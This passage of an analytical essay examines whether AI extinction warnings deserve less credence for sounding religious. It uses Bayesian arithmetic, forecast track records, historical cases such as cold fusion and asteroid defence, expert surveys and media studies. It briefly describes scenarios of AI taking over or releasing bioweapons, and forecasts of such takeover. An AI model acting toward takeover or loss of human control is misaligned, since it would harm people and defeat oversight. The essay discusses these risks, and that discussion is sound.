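Some predictions may also have failed because people acted on them. Landau-Taylor counts pollution among the apocalypses that never came, and he explains that most wealthy countries required industry to filter and treat its waste in the 1970s, and that manufacturers later replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A warning that leads people to remove the danger will look false afterwards. This can't explain Wulfstan's failed prediction, but it means that the absence of a disaster doesn't prove the warning was mistaken.

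Warnings about climate change also include themes of human greed, coming disaster and a better life for those who reform, and few scientists would dismiss them for that reason. Unlike prophets, climate scientists have a record of forecasts that other people could check. When researchers compared 17 older projections of global warming with the temperatures that followed, ten were consistent. It is therefore more useful to compare records of prediction than the tone of the predictions, which is at best a substitute for a record.

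### Why nobody could record a fulfilled prophecy

Premise two has a further problem when the prophecy is of human extinction. If such a prophecy had come true, nobody would be alive to record it. Anyone who checks the record will therefore find that every prediction of extinction has failed, whether the predictions were groundless or humanity was lucky to escape real dangers. This is survivorship bias, like judging the safety of a sea route by interviewing only the sailors who came home.

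This reply is sound, but it doesn't apply to most failed prophecies, which would have left witnesses if they had come true. People would have witnessed a Last Judgement, and some would have survived the famines predicted for the 1970s. The failure of such predictions is ordinary evidence that the people who made them were bad at predicting.

Survival can also be evidence even when the alternative leaves no observers. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds that they have all missed. Although he could not have observed his own death, he should still suspect that they missed on purpose, because that would make his survival much more likely. In the same way, humanity's long survival suggests that the dangers it has lived with, such as asteroids and volcanoes, were not very great. But no earlier century had a machine that could outthink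 everyone alive, so humanity's past survival is almost no evidence about the danger from such a machine.

### How much style can matter

If religious style, meaning talk of gods, salvation and the end of days, is more common in false warnings than in true ones, then it is evidence against a warning. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the strength of that evidence.

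If a listener who knows nothing else about 1,000 warnings of catastrophe thinks 10% are true, they would expect 100 true warnings and 900 false ones. If half of the true warnings and 70% of the false ones are in a religious style, there will be 50 true warnings and 630 false ones in that style. A warning in that style then has a 50 in 680 chance of being true, or about 7.4%. The table repeats the calculation for a much stronger link between style and falsehood, and for no link.

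| True warnings in religious style | False warnings in religious style | Belief after a religious-sounding warning | Belief after a plain one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 7.4% | 15.6% |
| 30% | 90% | 3.6% | 43.8% |
| 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% |

How much a warning's religious style should lower belief in it depends only on the ratio between the first two columns. To push belief from 10% down to 1%, religious style would have to be eleven times as common in false warnings as in true ones. To reach Briggs's "very close to zero", the ratio would have to be far more extreme or the starting belief much lower. Nobody has measured the real shares, and nobody can for warnings of extinction, because there are no confirmed true ones to count.

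The last column shows a consequence that critics of the style tend to overlook. Anyone who finds a warning less credible because it sounds religious must also find it more credible when it sounds plain. If a religious style cuts belief to 3.6%, the dry style of an engineering report should raise it to nearly 44%.

This causes trouble when different people give the same warning in different styles, as they do with AI. The claim that superintelligence could escape control is either true or false, and its probability can't be 3.6% when one person makes it and 44% when another does. A listener has to consider all the speakers together. The more speakers there are, the less the fact that some of them sound religious tells the listener about whether the warning is true. With the shares in the first row, and ten people who choose their style independently, the chance that at least one sounds religious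 is above 99.9% whether the warning is true or false. Learning that such a person exists therefore leaves the listener's belief in the warning at almost exactly 10%.

The existence of a church of AI is very poor evidence against Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, because any idea this widely discussed will attract somebody who worships it. Religious language is stronger evidence if it is common among the people who worked out the argument, because others rely on their judgement. Some of them came from a movement that hoped for immortality, so it seems reasonable to give their testimony slightly less weight. A listener should make this adjustment only once, though, since someone who gave the warnings a starting probability of 10% because the subject sounded like a cult has already made it.

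### Huw Price's low bar

Even if resemblance to a religion is a reason to doubt the warnings heavily, that may not settle what to do, because an unlikely danger can still deserve attention. Price's (2024) main argument in *Big bang, low bar* is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He doesn't try to prove that the danger is real. Price, a philosopher at Cambridge and Bonn, was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called talk of existential risk from AI "fearmongering", and more briefly to a *Washington Post* article that quoted critics who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research".

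His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned managers months earlier that rubber seals might fail, and on the eve of the launch they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. NASA officials said they were "appalled" by the advice, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman later found that NASA's engineers estimated it at closer to 1 in 100.

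Price suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude guide to the most risk anyone should accept from a technology that might end the species. Even a 1 in 10 million chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 800 expected deaths. The lowest figure in the table above, 3.6%, is 360,000 times higher than Price's limit. If his limit is right, the warning could deserve a hearing even if its religious style is a good reason to doubt it.

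Price also thinks that people who want to dismiss an extinction risk carry a heavier burden of proof than people who want to investigate it, because wrongly dismissing the risk would be far worse than wrongly investigating it. Criminal courts similarly make the prosecution prove its case because jailing an innocent person is considered worse than freeing a guilty one, and emergency rooms test many healthy people to avoid sending home one who is having a heart attack. Price therefore expects anyone who dismisses the risk, including experts, to show that they are almost certainly right. He doubts that many experts have seriously estimated the chance that they are mistaken.

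The obvious objection is that this reasoning would justify any alarming claim, provided the claimed harm is large enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky coined. An unarmed stranger demands someone's wallet and threatens to harm a trillion people by magic if he doesn't get it. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the harm is so large that, even multiplied by a tiny probability, it seems to favour handing over the wallet. Briggs's stranger could make the same demand on behalf of God.

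Price has two answers. The first is that, in practice, people have to consider whether those raising the alarm have relevant expertise, which rules out the mugger. The second is that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", so the puzzle about tiny probabilities does not arise. This answer has since gained support. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

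The survey would not persuade Landau-Taylor, because he thinks guesses about superintelligence are still guesses, however many there are. He is probably right that nobody can tell from the survey whether 10% is closer to the truth than 1%. But Price's argument requires only that a reasonable person could not be nearly certain that all these researchers are wrong. Their expertise in building neural networks doesn't guarantee foresight, but the mugger has no comparable expertise.

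The objection has more force when deciding what to do. Marc Andreessen's claim that slowing AI will lead to deaths also involves a very large harm with a probability well above zero, and so does a promise that AI will abolish death. Price's principle sets a low bar, so it is a reason to consider these claims as well as the warning, but it can't be used to choose among them. The case for banning superintelligence therefore needs a further argument about how likely each outcome is and which ones people could undo. Price does not claim otherwise, and he recommends only that the same community work on both the immediate and the long-term risks.

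### Predictions about what AI can do

People who expected rapid progress in AI have a record that can be checked, and lately it has been good. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Alexander (2026) compares Pinker's doubts from 2019, 2022 and 2023 with what happened next. The 2022 argument included a puzzle that GPT-2 and GPT-3, early language models from OpenAI, could not solve. It asked how many trophies are on a table after someone puts two there and adds another. Alexander expected larger models to solve such puzzles, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could solve it, and by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander chose the examples himself during a dispute, but it would be hard to choose others that reversed the result.

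Measurements show the same thing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post from the evaluation group METR, tracks the "time horizon" of AI models. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

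The longer record of AI forecasts is worse. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported that most people in AI were disappointed with the results of 25 years of research. Japan spent $850 million on its Fifth Generation computer project, which ended in 1992 having achieved little. In 1993 Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that deadline passed in 2023. A sceptic who had doubted every bold forecast since 1950 would have been right for decades and then badly wrong.

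Recent forecasts have missed in both directions. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and others published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research and then, in one of its endings, killing nearly everyone. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded its forecasts for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they revised to about 75% in July. The scenario predicted that the best model would solve 85% of a well-known set of software-repair problems by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, though, slightly exceeded the forecast.

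By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought AI was speeding up progress sooner than *AI 2027* had forecast. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated that this put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. Their result is very uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Still, they published their numbers in advance and then reported which were too high, which is not much like what Wulfstan did.

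### Predictions of catastrophe

None of this tests the prediction that AI will kill people in large numbers or take control from them. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the scenario's passage in which an AI releases biological weapons in major cities, and notes that 2027 was then about six weeks away, which makes the deadline look closer than it is. The scenario gave 2027 as the most likely year for AI that matches human abilities, and it sets the massacre in mid-2030.

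Others have given nearer dates. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Buck Shlegeris, who in November 2026 gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, whether by killing or enslaving them or through wars and other damage along the way. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. The periods these forecasts cover have not yet ended.

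The political scientist John Mueller thinks the passage of time will never prove AI extinction warnings wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), he contrasts the people who give these warnings with Hans Morgenthau, who declared in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war and lost credibility as the years went by. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance can say after an uneventful decade that he was 90% right.

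Mueller is correct about any single forecast, but a series of forecasts can be tested. Suppose a listener thinks two forecasters are equally likely to be right, one who gives catastrophe a 20% chance each year and one who gives it 1%. After one year without a catastrophe, the listener should give the first forecaster about a 45% chance of being right, only slightly less than before. If both forecasters repeat their numbers each year, that chance should fall to about 26% after five such years and about 11% after ten. Shlegeris's forecast also mostly avoids the survivorship problem, because many of the outcomes he describes would leave plenty of people alive to observe them.

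Until then, the success of the capability forecasts can only partly support the warnings, because someone can correctly predict what a technology will be able to do and still be wrong that it will end civilisation. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin told the British parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and that air power would do more than anything else to destroy it. Bombers flattened whole cities in the Second World War, but European civilisation survived.

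The predicted catastrophe still requires very capable AI to be built, so evidence that such AI is coming raises the estimated risk. Suppose someone once thought that AI that outperforms people at nearly everything had a 50% chance of arriving in the next few decades, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did. The overall risk was 5%. If recent progress raises the first figure to 90% and leaves the second unchanged, the risk becomes 9%. The remaining disagreement is over the second figure, and neither METR's measurements of task length nor a thousand years of failed predictions of apocalypse provide much evidence about it.

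## How the fear of ridicule affects what experts say

People who rely on experts to judge the danger of AI also draw conclusions from what the experts don't say. If thousands of AI researchers never mention extinction because they fear that colleagues will associate them with a church of AI, a senator may reasonably conclude that they don't believe in the danger. The fringe then lowers the credibility of the warning without changing anyone's view of the evidence.

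An expert's silence about AI risk is weaker evidence that they aren't worried if worried experts rarely speak up. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular researcher is worried about AI risk, and knows that researchers who aren't worried never raise the subject. If 80% of worried researchers would speak up, this one's silence should lower the estimate to about 17%. If only 5% would, the estimate should fall only to about 49%. An outsider who doesn't know how much researchers fear ridicule will infer too much from their silence.

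### The reputation trap

Huw Price, who argued that even an improbable disaster deserves attention, calls this situation a reputation trap. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022) develops the idea from cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions like those in the sun can happen near room temperature. In 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced evidence of it. Other laboratories failed to repeat their result, and the subject became a notorious example of bad science.

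Price thinks the reasoning since then has been circular. Scientists ignore new results because they consider cold fusion pseudoscience, and they consider it pseudoscience because the early attempts to repeat the experiment failed. Only a respectable scientist could break the circle by examining the new results, but anyone who does so risks their reputation. A scientist at a US Navy laboratory recalled that people in the field had considered the subject "a career ender". Price's article about cold fusion was due to appear in an anthology of Australian science writing until a physicist on the committee vetoed it.

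Experts asked for their opinion of cold fusion were less dismissive than its reputation suggests. In 2004 the US Department of Energy asked 18 reviewers to assess the evidence. A third of them found the evidence for nuclear reactions at least somewhat convincing, and nearly all 18 agreed that funding agencies should consider well-designed proposals.

Price was also thinking of AI. In 2012, while planning the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, he said that people saw some of its topics as "a bit flakey". The founders decided to use Cambridge's reputation and their own to offset this impression. Five years later the centre held a workshop to which it invited scientists who felt that their work had damaged their standing, and the speakers included researchers on AI risk.

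### Where the reasoning can fail

Cold fusion is an awkward example, because the scientists who avoided it may have been right. In 2015 Price expected the field to become mainstream soon, encouraged by the engineer Andrea Rossi's claim to have built a reactor that produced useful amounts of heat. Rossi's American backers later refused to pay him an $89 million success fee because the test of his reactor hadn't convinced them. Price had bet on Rossi and on a rival company, and in 2019 three physicists ruled that he had lost. A $10 million research programme funded by Google found no excess heat.

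Price replies that scientists were obliged to look anyway because the world needs clean energy, and that failing to look is blameworthy even if there was nothing to find, just as reckless driving is blameworthy even when nobody gets hurt. This is a good argument about what to study, but it doesn't show that the scientists who stayed silent were privately open-minded. Price also grants that most fringe ideas turn out to be wrong and that reputation traps usually serve science well.

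The theory can make it too easy to explain away criticism. Price tells readers who think he is flaky but haven't studied the evidence that their reaction is a symptom of the trap. That may be true of many of them, but a physicist who has read the papers and found them weak will also avoid the subject, and an outsider can't tell that physicist from one who fears ridicule. Evidence for a trap has to show that experts privately think something different from what they say publicly, or that they suffered for saying what they think.

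Experts may also decline to join a campaign for reasons unrelated to their reputations. For example, an expert can want the danger of AI studied and still have sincere reasons not to sign a call for a ban.

### Drexler, Smalley and the money for nanotechnology

Eric Drexler's book on molecular manufacturing, *Engines of Creation* (1986), described both a utopia and a catastrophe. He imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything, including more assemblers, and wrote that people would use them to "remake our world or destroy it". Novelists took up the idea. *Too Little, Too Late?* (Bennett and Sarewitz, 2005) counts at least 37 science fiction novels about nanotechnology between 1985 and 2000.

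The United States government funded nanotechnology despite the field's association with fringe techno-utopians. In 2000 it launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative with $270 million. Within months Bill Joy, chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that self-replicating machines could get out of control and that scientists should give up some lines of research. Joy was too eminent to dismiss as a crank, so the initiative's supporters attacked his premise that such machines were possible.

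Their best-known spokesman was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. He argued in 2001 that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers". Smalley and Drexler then debated in an exchange of letters, published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Smalley ended by telling Drexler that he and the people around him "have scared our children". The following year, *The incredible shrinking man* (Regis, 2004) described Drexler as an "industry outcast".

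The Foresight Institute says that Smalley dismissed Joy's concerns because they threatened government funding. Drexler co-founded the institute, so it is hardly neutral, but Bennett and Sarewitz, who study science policy, suspect something similar. They suggest, while admitting that they are speculating, that if self-replicating machines were possible, there would be a strong case for giving up some research. Scientists found that unthinkable, on this account, so they had to consider the machines impossible. A simpler explanation is that Smalley believed what he said about the chemistry. Nanotechnology has developed quite differently from how Drexler imagined it.

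Research on Drexler's scenario received almost no funding. In December 2003 President Bush signed a nanotechnology research law that provided for a study of "molecular self-assembly". Nanotechnology Now's *Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) complained that it provided for no study of molecular manufacturing. The New Atlantis later wrote that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even for the exploratory experiments that the National Research Council had called for in 2006.

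Research on more ordinary harms received more support, though little at first. Bennett and Sarewitz estimate that studies of nanotechnology's effects on society received about $10 million in the initiative's first four years, less than 0.4% of federal spending on the field. The Human Genome Project had to spend 5% of its budget on comparable studies. The 2003 law then required research centres to address ethical and environmental concerns, and the National Science Foundation offered about $2.6 million a year for a new centre on nanotechnology in society.

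Drexler's reputation probably doesn't explain the low early spending, because social scientists had shown almost no interest in nanotechnology before the money arrived. Congress also seems to have been less worried than the scientists about associating with people who held strange views. Ray Kurzweil and the president of the Foresight Institute both testified at a House hearing, and one representative got artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity" included in the law as a subject for study.

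The dispute therefore seems to have discouraged research only on the most extreme danger. If the same happened in AI, researchers would feel free to study biased software and job losses but would avoid studying extinction, and a count of all papers on the harms of AI would not reveal the gap.

### Asteroids and the "giggle factor"

Asteroid researchers had much better evidence than Drexler, but people still laughed at them, a reaction researchers called the giggle factor. "We got laughed at a lot", Lindley Johnson, the head of NASA's planetary defence programme, told Davis in *Risky business* (2021). His colleague Don Yeomans, quoted in The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013), remembered people asking, "Yeah, when was the last time?"

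The astronomer Clark Chapman took part in these events and described them in detail in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998). In 1988 he and David Morrison proposed a talk on the present danger of impacts for a conference on mass extinctions. The organisers rejected it, partly because they feared it would distort rational discussion of what killed the dinosaurs. They later allowed only a poster. *Science* would not send a later article by the two men out for review, but *Nature* published it in 1994.

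Asteroid defence also attracted embarrassing allies. In 1992 the physicist Edward Teller and other supporters of space-based missile defence attended a workshop at Los Alamos on how to stop an asteroid. Many of the proposals reused technology designed to shoot down missiles, and Teller wanted to practise by deflecting an asteroid with a bomb. The organisers kept reporters out, which made the press more suspicious. NASA printed as few copies of the workshop's report as it could and issued no press release.

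Chapman thinks NASA kept its distance at least partly because of the ridicule and Teller's plans, but the official in charge also thought the subject competed with the basic research he preferred. NASA never published the report of a 1981 workshop on the hazard. Chapman interviewed those involved and concluded that this was because the chairman, Gene Shoemaker, had been too busy to finish it, not because its discussion of nuclear explosives was controversial, as some people had suspected.

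Most planetary scientists accepted the danger of asteroid and comet impacts by about 1990, but the public needed visible evidence. In July 1994, fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark spots as large as the Earth, which people could see through small telescopes. Chapman writes that the public then began to see the hazard as a distinct possibility rather than a theoretical curiosity.

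Funding came more slowly. In 1995 NASA sent Congress a plan for finding dangerous asteroids but advised against starting it, and by 1998 it was still spending less than $2 million a year on the search. That year a false alarm about an asteroid made headlines, Congress held hearings, and NASA opened an office for dangerous asteroids.

In 2013 an asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,600 people. Johnson, quoted by NASA, called it "a cosmic wake-up call". NASA took on responsibility for defending the planet from impacts in 2016, according to *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, 2022). Davis reports that by 2021 its budget for this was almost 40 times what it had been 15 years earlier, though still less than 1% of the agency's spending. Officials now take even small probabilities seriously. When astronomers estimated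 a 1% chance that an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2032, NASA's acting planetary defence officer called that "an important threshold" in Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses*.

The ridicule faded after people had seen impacts happen, even though the embarrassing allies were still around. As late as 1996, an Air Force study recommended a military system to defend the planet. This should reassure people who worry about embarrassing allies of their own, but AI researchers might have to wait longer for a demonstration, because humanity can't watch another civilization lose control of its AI the way it can watch a comet hit another planet. Smaller accidents or fast progress might have a similar effect, though.

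### Why AI researchers kept quiet before 2023

Several people have said that worrying about AI used to be bad for a researcher's reputation. They include the speakers at Price's workshop and the researchers who told the Singularity Institute they could feel awkward working there. Most of these accounts come from people who already worked on the risk or had been asked about joining those who did. They don't show how many others were worried and kept quiet.

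Anonymous surveys are better evidence of what experts believe. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had presented work at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines able to do every task better than people would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. Most of the people invited did not answer, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Even so, researchers who had examined the danger and rejected it would not have given such answers, so outsiders who took the field's silence for disagreement were probably mistaken.

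Experts may have stayed silent for reasons other than fear of ridicule. Someone who puts the danger at 5% and several decades away has little reason to bring it up at work. Geoffrey Hinton told *The New York Times* in May 2023 that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further. By his own account, he had been quiet because he saw no urgency. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, has suggested that researchers avoid thinking about how their work might do harm because they want to feel good about it.

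### The statements of 2023

Hinton said that he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. He was therefore trying to avoid a conflict with his employer's interests, but his departure probably made it easier for people who did fear ridicule to speak. He and Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and after they spoke out it was harder to call a graduate student a crank for having the same worry.

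The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk on 30 May 2023, with Hinton and Bengio at the top of the list of signatories. According to its introduction, "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and the signatures were meant to help by making it common knowledge how many people were worried. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told *The New York Times* that even people in AI wrongly believed only a handful of their colleagues were worried, while many expressed concern in private.

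Publishing the names of worried researchers together could matter even if it changes nobody's view of AI. Suppose 100 researchers are all worried, but each will speak only after ten others have. Nobody speaks, and each concludes from the silence that the other 99 are calm. If someone collects their names privately and publishes them all on one day, nobody has to go first.

The statement was also short enough that experts could sign it without being associated with people they wanted to keep their distance from. Its 22 words did not mention superintelligence, a date or a remedy. A signatory didn't have to support the ban Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted or the pause an open letter had called for two months earlier.

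The ridicule continued in June, when Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". But outsiders learn more from an open dispute between three prizewinners than from silence, because they can see that experts disagree.

People inside the AI safety movement worried about how it looked. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews from March 2023 to February 2024 in which 17 AI safety experts were asked about the movement's mistakes. Four thought that some voices were too extreme or weird, and they criticised Yudkowsky's certainty and PauseAI's protests. Two others thought that jargon such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, made the movement seem like a cult. One respondent, David Krueger, thought instead that people were too scared of sensational language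 such as "AI might take over", which he considered clear and good at getting attention.

Other complaints were more common. Nine of the 17 interviewees thought the movement relied too much on abstract theory, and eight thought it was too insular. The interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone, so these are minimum numbers. All 17 already took the risk seriously, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available. The interviews therefore show what embarrassed the movement's members, but not whether the same things kept other researchers away.

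### What researchers think now, and whether they can say it

Researchers' anonymous estimates of the danger barely changed between 2022 and 2023, which suggests that the public statements of 2023 had not mainly changed their minds. Grace and colleagues repeated their survey in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and again in the autumn of 2023, when 2,778 researchers replied. The median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% both times, as in 2016. Researchers were suddenly saying in public what many had been telling survey-takers for years, as Price's theory would predict.

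The survey respondents' forecasts of when the danger might arrive did change. In 2022 they gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later they gave the same odds for 2047. A researcher who had kept quiet because the problem seemed remote would have had a new reason to speak, even if it hurt his reputation. Speaking became less risky to reputations in the same months that the problem became more urgent, so the surveys can't separate the two effects.

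More recent surveys suggest that most experts are now concerned, though they don't support every proposed remedy. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In the same year, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 70% opposed halting research on artificial general intelligence until there was a way to control it fully. A worried researcher who doesn't call for a halt may therefore simply oppose one.

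Field also found that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, although it is central to the usual case for worrying about AI. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. A reputation trap could produce this pattern, since people avoid reading about subjects they are embarrassed to be associated with. But people also avoid reading about dangers they find implausible, so the pattern doesn't show whether the unfamiliarity or the lack of concern came first.

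None of these surveys included a question about whether researchers felt free to say what they thought, and no survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have included one. A survey could measure how much researchers hold back simply by randomly assigning them to answer the same question about extinction either anonymously or under their own names, then comparing the two groups' answers.

Such a test would need to distinguish fear of colleagues from fear of employers. *Big Picture AI Safety* notes that contracts limit what some researchers can say about AI companies they have left, in a few cases for life. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies not to retaliate against people who raise concerns about risk. Some signed anonymously, although the heads of both companies had signed the statement on extinction a year earlier.

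## How news coverage presents extreme claims about AI

Even when worried researchers speak openly, most people hear only the ones journalists quote. Suppose 10 of 100 experts hold extreme views, some expecting paradise and others extinction, and reporters quote each of them ten times as often as each of the other 90. Those ten will supply just over half of the quotations. A reader who assumes the quoted experts are typical will think extreme views are about five times as common as they are, even if every quotation is accurate.

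### Why extreme speakers get attention

Forecasts of extinction and promises to cure every disease both fit into a headline. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball complains that such claims will always get more clicks than a description of AI as a useful tool and a "slop factory". Some technologists dislike what they see as an obsession with "killer robots", according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, though other people, as the title suggests, think reporters are too kind to the industry.

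Extreme coverage may also be partly due to the technology itself. For Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt asked AI journalists why coverage had become so extreme. One pointed out that people do not associate every transformative technology with existential risk. If AI could do more good or harm than a social network, a reporter who quotes large claims about it is not necessarily exaggerating.

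Stories about AI also tend to pair salvation with doom. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) describes a typical story, "thick with theological overtones", in which humanity approaches a threshold that leads either to the destruction of all life or to its rescue. Sometimes the same person expresses both hope and fear. In a 2023 post quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, Sam Altman called the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most important "and hopeful, and scary" project in human history.

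This pairing could make it harder for people who warn about AI to benefit from contrast with the enthusiasts. When people see two things side by side, as with the photographs of faces, they can judge them to be more alike. An article that quotes Ray Kurzweil and Geoffrey Hinton in neighbouring paragraphs presents them in a similar way. Nobody seems to have tested this with news stories, and an article that presents the two men as opponents might make them seem more different instead.

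A speaker's visibility evidently depends on fame and company size as well as extreme views. In a media-monitoring firm's study of 12,000 articles from 2025, reported in Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders and Elon Musk 27%, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, received 4%. Yet that same year Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

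### How often extinction appears in the news

Early coverage of ChatGPT was often alarming. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, sorted 671 British headlines about AI from January to May 2023 into themes. The largest theme, "impending danger", accounted for 37%. Another 26% explained the technology or announced a new product, 13% described something useful it could do, and 11% were about its mistakes or misuse. The rest were mostly jokes and reports by journalists who had tried a chatbot.

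The 37% includes headlines about job losses as well as extinction. One reported Musk's warning of "annihilation", while another read "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk". The theme also appeared outside the tabloids, accounting for 47% of headlines in *The Times* compared with 29% in the *Daily Mail*, though the *Mail* supplied only about 30 headlines in all. Roe and Perkins stopped collecting on 30 May, the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so they missed most of the headlines it prompted.

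A larger study counted the harms described in the articles themselves. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model identified 16,312 that reported at least one harm from AI and summarised each harm. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries into categories by hand, and the model then sorted the rest. An article could fall into several categories.

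| Kind of harm | Share of the articles that reported any harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy violations and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual images made without consent | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction or loss of control | 7.2% |
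| Environmental, such as carbon emissions | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in about one in 14 of the articles that reported harm, or 2.8% of all the articles collected. These figures are approximate. The researchers judged 14.6% of the model's labels plainly wrong after comparing them with their own, and paywalls and dead links kept them from reading about three quarters of the articles they had found. But stories about economic harm made up 25.3%, and the true number of stories about extinction could rival that only if the model had missed most of them.

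Simon's *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* found that about 10% of all stories in more than 1,600 English-language outlets mentioned AI between January 2025 and June 2026. If 2.8% of those stories mentioned existential risk, as in the earlier sample, someone reading ten news stories a day would see the subject mentioned about once every five weeks. That is often enough to have heard of it, but not to learn much about the argument.

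Outlets on the political right mentioned existential risk slightly more often than those on the left (9.1% of articles reporting harm, compared with 6.8%). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same three researchers, looked more closely at six countries, using articles from the same period and database. When writing about failures of AI safety, left-leaning American outlets focused on problems such as guardrails that users could easily break, while right-leaning outlets focused on extinction and loss of control. However, the right-leaning outlets accounted for only about 460 articles, and they wrote much more about misuse, including the fear that governments would "make AI woke".

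Research on tone suggests that some of the gloom in news coverage of AI has little to do with AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to identify the moral and tone of 8,924 articles about AI, published between 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American stories were more likely to have a cautionary moral and had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere. But the same North American outlets were negative in 40.8% of a comparison set of articles that were not mainly about AI, so they were less negative about AI than about other subjects.

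Once Piper and Pearman accounted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. A foreign reader of American newspapers could therefore easily overestimate how much Americans fear AI in particular.

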